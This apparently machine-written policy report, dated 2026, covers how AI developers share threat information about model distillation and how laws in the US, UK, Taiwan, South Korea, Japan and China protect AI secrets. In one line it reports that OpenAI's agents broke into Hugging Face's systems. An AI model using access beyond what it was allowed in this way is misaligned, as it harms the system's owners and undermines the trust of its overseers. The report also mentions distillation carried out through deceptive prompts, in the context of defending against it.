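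By April 2026 the exchange also covered distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect copying that broke their terms. They own three of the four model families in the September advisory, so together they can see much more of a campaign than any one of them could alone.

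SpaceXAI, which makes the fourth family, Grok, is not a member. Just Security points out that no start-ups or smaller companies are members either. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July, is also outside the group. A small membership makes it easier for companies to trust each other with sensitive details, but copiers can turn to non-members' models, and smaller targets get less warning.

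In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing threat information. It described voluntary briefings to government as one form this sharing could take.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for sharing. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share *cyber threat indicators* (technical signs of an attack) or defensive measures with each other or the government under its rules, and it provides an antitrust exemption. Information that companies give the government is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators may not use it in enforcement actions against them. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

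Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025 and has since revived it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two gaps in protection, while Matishak's account in The Record mentions "a handful". The latest extension ran only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

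A longer renewal has support from both parties and from the Trump administration. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social-media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with threat indicators. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee next year, so the extension's prospects should improve.

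The uncertainty also affects Gold Eagle. A senior White House official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Renewing the Act unchanged would leave it unclear how far it covers distillation. The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion may apply to someone who shares an ordinary subscription with colleagues, but arguably not to a copier who uses false identities or deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. He suggested renewing the present law for a few years to give lawmakers time to write the changes.

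The administration is considering other ways to encourage reporting. On 12 November, the president's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, describes options under discussion but no new legal protection.

### Antitrust and customer data

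The leading AI developers compete for the same customers, and Just Security argues that fear of breaking antitrust law has kept them from coordinating a response to distillation. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months, and someone copying a model could finish before it arrives.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, calls such legal obstacles a myth. It points out that the two agencies have long accepted properly designed exchanges of technical threat data, which differ from exchanges of prices or sales figures.

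This is a good answer for malware or an intruder's network address. It is less convincing for distillation, where the useful evidence is often who the customers are, how much they use their accounts and what they ask. The 2015 Act does not allow competitors to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. If several developers agreed to ban the same customer, a court might treat that as a boycott even if their motive was security.

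Companies can reduce the risk by sharing signs of copying and letting each developer decide what to do about an account. That would also protect honest customers, such as researchers whose testing looks like copying, because one company's mistake would not lock them out of every leading model. Representative Bob Latta's proposed antitrust exemption would give companies more freedom to cooperate, but it needs similar safeguards.

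### Why earlier programmes attracted few users

Legal protection has not been enough to make companies use a federal sharing system. Under the 2015 Act, the Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets computers exchange signs of attacks without a person handling each one. The Internet Governance Project cites reports by the department's inspector general and a joint review by several agencies:

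- The number of participants has fallen by 65% since its peak in 2020.
- By 2024 only 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants remained, which implies a peak of about 300.
- The volume of indicators rose in 2024, but a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

Many organisations ignored the indicators because they came with too little explanation for anyone to act on them safely. The Internet Governance Project concludes that Congress should not revive the 2015 Act and opposes the new clearinghouse.

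The figures are strong evidence against the automated system but weaker evidence against the Act, because they leave out information that companies share directly with each other, which the Act also protects. The think tank FDD, which supports renewal, argues that without the Act, lawyers will restrict what companies share. But its best example, the oil and gas companies' refusal, came after CIPAC closed, while the Act was still in force. The example therefore supports protecting meetings more than it supports renewing the Act.

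Daniel's account partly supports each side. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term law expired, though short extensions kept protection in place for most of that time. He thought the uncertainty might discourage organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That could matter more for AI developers than for banks, which have exchanged threat information for decades.

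The Internet Governance Project would rather give defenders better tools. It cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let security partners use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. This approach works for software flaws because each company has a strong reason to fix its own systems, but it does not help a company find someone copying its model when that person's earlier activity is recorded only in a rival's logs.

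Developers can learn from the automated system's failure when deciding what to share. A list of network addresses would soon be out of date, because copiers replace their accounts within hours. A description of the skill the copier wanted, the wording its requests had in common and the date they began could be more useful to another developer.

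## How governments outside the United States protect AI secrets

In Taiwan and South Korea, taking a secret about an officially listed technology for use abroad is a serious crime, whoever the recipient is. Prosecutors there don't have to prove intent to help a foreign state. American prosecutors lost the espionage charges against Linwei Ding because they could not show that he meant to help the Chinese state when he copied Google's files. Britain also requires a link to a foreign power. China protects its AI technology with export rules and limits on who may leave the country.

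| | Main law on theft | Who leads | Technologies listed in advance? | Limits on jobs or travel? | Link to a foreign state required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Security Act 2023 | MI5 and counter-terrorism police | Only for screening investments | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | National Security Act | Prosecutors and the Investigation Bureau | Yes | Travel to China, for some staff | No, intended use abroad is enough |
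| South Korea | Industrial Technology Protection Act | Industry ministry | Yes | Job limits, by contract | No, knowing of use abroad is enough |
| Japan | Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Police and the economy ministry | Only for secret patents | No | No |
| China | Criminal Law and export catalogue | Commerce ministry | Yes, with AI additions in draft | Yes | No |

### Britain's trade-secret offence

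The National Security Act replaced espionage laws from 1911, 1920 and 1939. Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) lists three new offences: obtaining or disclosing protected information, doing the same with trade secrets, and assisting a foreign intelligence service. For the trade-secret offence, section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* (2023) requires prosecutors to prove four things:

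1. The defendant obtained, copied, recorded, kept or disclosed a trade secret, or gave someone access to it.
2. The defendant had no authority to do so.
3. The defendant knew this, or ought reasonably to have known it.
4. The conduct met the "foreign power condition".

The maximum sentence is 14 years. A defendant meets the foreign power condition in section 31 by acting for a foreign power, or with its help or agreement, if they knew or should have known of its involvement. Intending to benefit a foreign power also meets the condition. Prosecutors do not have to identify the country, and a governing party such as the Chinese Communist Party counts as a foreign power.

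The British offence protects AI companies more than American law does in two respects. An American owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Under the British definition, it is enough that one would expect such information to be protected, so a careless start-up is still covered. The offence also includes retaining a secret, not just taking it. Ding copied most of his files months before he approached Chinese state organisations. A British prosecutor with similar facts could base the charge on the later months, when he still had the files and had the state in mind.

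The offence does not cover theft for a purely commercial rival. Since *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, English courts have not treated confidential information as property that a person can steal. An engineer who took model weights to another British company might have committed fraud or computer misuse, but the former employer's trade-secret claim would be civil.

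Nobody appears to have been publicly convicted under section 2. In the closest case, a jury convicted Howard Phillips in 2025 of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and the judge sentenced him to seven years. He had offered his services to two undercover British officers posing as Russian agents, which made the foreign link easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove against an engineer whose only contact was a recruiter or a start-up.

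British ministers can also stop a transfer that involves no theft. In July 2022 they used the National Security and Investment Act to block the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The Act names 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, in which buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions.

### Advice from the security services

Two British agencies advise technology companies on avoiding theft. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, deals with buildings, staff and business partners. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with computer systems. Their joint *Secure Innovation* guidance is for young companies that may have no security staff. It tells them to give one board member responsibility for security, identify the assets whose loss would harm them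 most, restrict access to those assets, and check investors, suppliers and customers before sharing anything valuable.

The NPSA also warns professionals about strangers who approach them on networking sites. In October 2023 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

This advice would considerably improve a start-up's security but add little to a frontier developer's. It is voluntary, and the agencies do not publish figures on how many companies follow it or whether those companies lose fewer secrets.

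### Taiwan and the 2-nanometre secrets

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to cover trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which the National Science and Technology Council lists. Taking one of these secrets for China or another foreign power carries 5 to 12 years in prison. Taking one in order to use it outside Taiwan carries 3 to 10 years, even if no government is involved.

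The best-known case concerns TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its newest process in mass production is the 2-nanometre process. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. The American radio station WOKV reported that a judge found he then used his friendships with former colleagues to collect TSMC's secrets.

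According to ifeng's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, Chen met his former colleagues in restaurants and private homes from mid-2023. He asked them to log in to TSMC's database remotely, then used a phone to photograph more than ten confidential documents on screen. Software that monitors uploads, like Google's in the Ding case, would not have detected this, because the files never left the database.

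In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other engineers to six, three and two years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary T$150 million, about $5 million, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years* (2026). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)), 11 months after prosecutors brought the first charges.

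Chen's sentence is more than ten times as long as Ding's, although the company that stood to gain was Japanese and neither state was accused of involvement. Prosecutors in Britain or the United States could not have treated such a case as espionage. Taiwanese law also makes an employer liable for a worker's theft unless the employer did its best to prevent it. American law does not presume that a company is liable when it hires someone with stolen files, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI. The fine was small for Tokyo Electron, but the conviction gives other suppliers a reason to check what recruits bring with them.

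A newer case does involve China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) describes charges against a former deputy manager accused of copying 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into an espionage network with links to the Chinese military.

Taiwan's national-security law covers AI mainly through hardware. Its first list of protected technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries and covered chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, but did not include language model weights. The government has since lengthened the list. Someone who stole unlisted weights for use abroad could still face up to ten years in prison under Taiwan's ordinary Trade Secrets Act.

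Taiwan also requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting China. The requirement normally continues for three years after they leave the job, and violators can be fined up to T$10 million.

### South Korea's two lists

South Korea has protected "national core technologies" since 2006 under the Industrial Technology Protection Act. The industry ministry keeps the list, which covers more than 70 technologies in fields such as chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. A company that developed a listed technology with state money needs the government's approval to export it, while other owners must notify the ministry.

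Until July 2025, South Korean prosecutors had to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, and defendants could answer that they had only wanted a better job. Prosecutors now only have to prove that the defendant knew it would be used abroad. The minimum sentence for leaking a core technology overseas is three years, and the maximum fine has risen from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won.

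A second law, from 2022, covers "strategic technologies". A company can designate key specialists, with their consent, and agree limits with them on moving to foreign competitors, although an employee whose promotion depends on saying yes may not feel free to refuse. If the company fears a leak abroad, it can ask the ministry for the specialists' travel records, which is less severe than a travel ban.

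In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court, ruling at first instance, sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. Samsung had spent heavily on the technology, an 18-nanometre process, and CXMT used what it received to develop its own chips. Prosecutors had to show where the secrets went, but not that the Chinese government had asked for them.

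The Korean lists, like Taiwan's, grew out of manufacturing. They can protect the memory chips that AI computers need, but the weights and training methods of a Korean language model do not fit easily into them. An AI developer would mostly rely on Korea's general trade-secret law, which also punishes leaks abroad more heavily than leaks at home.

With an official list, employees can see which secrets carry the heaviest penalties, and prosecutors don't have to argue about a technology's importance. A list works best for technologies that change slowly enough for officials to describe them. A chipmaking process stays valuable for years, but a training technique could lose its value before a ministry finishes consulting on whether and how to list it.

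### Japan's narrower rules

Japan's economic-security laws cover AI only in part. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government funds research in critical fields, including AI, and can require participants to keep sensitive information confidential. It can also withhold publication of patents in 25 listed areas, mostly with military uses. A second law, in force since May 2025, created security clearances for people who handle sensitive economic information. It protects information that the government holds and has designated, so a private developer's weights would not normally qualify.

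Such a developer would depend on Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which punishes trade-secret theft with up to ten years in prison, and with larger fines if the secret goes abroad. In February 2025 the Tokyo District Court convicted Quan Hengdao, a Chinese researcher at a Japanese state laboratory, of sending data about a fluorine compound to a Chinese company. The court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years.

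### China's export rules

China's leading AI developers now have secrets to protect, though American officials usually discuss the country as a destination for stolen AI technology. China's Supreme People's Court has counted algorithms, data and computer programs as trade secrets since 2020, a definition that should cover unpublished weights. Stealing trade secrets carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison, and passing them to any foreign organisation or person is a separate crime.

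Many of the other measures are new, and some are known only from anonymous sources.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules on sending technical staff abroad as part of an investment | In force since 1 July |
| Exit bans on industrial or technological security grounds | In force since 15 September |
| Registration before exporting listed AI technologies | In force since 16 October |
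| Bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Draft, with comments closed on 15 November |
| Official approval for key AI staff to travel | Press reports |
| Limits on foreign use of the best Chinese models | Press reports, not in the October draft |

The registration duty comes from *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry. Before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, a company must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The duty also applies when a foreign party takes over the technology's owner, and to deals already under way.

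The same notice proposed permanent controls. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would cover the weights, source code and other core parts of models that have at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights) or rank in the world's top ten on certain tests. A rule based on size alone would miss smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, as Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 does.

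China has proposed banning the export of some technologies altogether. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government functions. The proposed bans also cover software that writes and mutates malicious code. Exporting tools that help people find software flaws would require a licence.

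AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would still let foreigners use any model through websites, apps and APIs. Running a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export, though Chinese companies using their own data centres there would get simplified licences. The draft would help prevent the loss of weights but not distillation, since a foreign rival could still collect a Chinese model's answers.

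China's export controls are less strict for open-weight models. They exclude technology already in the public domain, but a company would need a licence to publish a new model. The Ministry of Commerce promises to grant these licences almost at once, according to its answers to reporters in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Beijing could later slow the release of open models by taking longer to issue licences.

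A social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was six days after the duty to register began, so registration does not seem to have delayed them for long.

Beijing had reportedly considered going further. In June, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's leading models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to three sources cited by Reuters (Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The talks covered open and closed models, some of them unreleased, and penalties for leaking or stealing the technology (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*). Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its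 AI models* pointed out that such limits could raise costs for American businesses and weaken China's offer of open models to poorer countries. These drawbacks may explain why the October draft did not restrict online access, though the ministry has not said so.

### Limits on travel

The exit rules that China put into effect in September are published law. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), officials can stop people from leaving the country, even if they haven't been convicted, on suspicion of breaking its rules on exports or the technology trade in a way that could endanger its industries or technology.

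Evidence for the wider system of approvals comes from press reports. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. China had long applied similar rules to some state employees. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) adds that officials choose people by their importance to national priorities, not only by job title. The least supported of the three claims comes from a Russian security-news report, Antipov's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026), which said in September that the restrictions had spread to families.

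Travel limits are meant to protect the methods that researchers know, but they also restrict many people who have no intention of revealing anything. If officials decide whom to restrict by strategic importance, a junior engineer cannot easily know before taking a job whether it will mean giving up foreign conferences or visits to relatives.

A researcher named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep the connections they need to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder to do so. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li says that the know-how people pass on by working together, which Li calls "the tacit layer", stops moving. China could lose too, because Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again.

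The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls China's controls coercive and urges Western countries to keep researchers through better funding and carefully designed security instead. Some democracies also restrict people who have done nothing wrong, though Taiwan's travel rule and Korea's job limits are much narrower than China's exit bans. Britain has no comparable limits, but the University of Cambridge's guidance, *National Security Act 2023*, warns researchers that the Act could affect their collaborations and the commercial use of their work.

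### What allies have agreed

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) share intelligence and have all adopted Britain's *Secure Innovation* advice. Their security chiefs announced five principles in California in October 2023: know the threats, and secure the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. A year later the countries published shared guidance based on these principles. The guidance is voluntary in all five countries, and a start-up with offices in London and Sydney can follow much the same advice in both.

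The allied document that comes closest to addressing AI theft is the NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries, including Japan and South Korea, endorsed in November 2023. The guidelines warn that an attacker can reproduce a model by obtaining its weights or by querying it through a service, and they advise developers to put controls on the query interface. They therefore anticipated distillation, but treated it as a technical risk for each company to manage. The signatories did not promise to investigate or penalise copiers.

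Two political agreements also mention weights. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, from October 2023, calls for strong security and gives protecting weights as an example. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for their unreleased weights. One was Zhipu, now Z.AI, which American agencies later accused of distilling American models, meaning training its own models on their answers. The Seoul commitment did not prohibit distillation.

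No binding international agreement appears to cover weights or distillation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, would be the obvious place for one on weights, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States therefore acted alone when it briefly controlled exports of weights in 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report discusses working with allies for about a page, under the last of its five headings.

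To reach an agreement on distillation, allies would first have to decide what counts as wrongful copying. The agreement would also have to cover copying by companies in friendly countries. In the TSMC case, the company that stood to benefit was Japanese, and Japan is one of Taiwan's closest partners.
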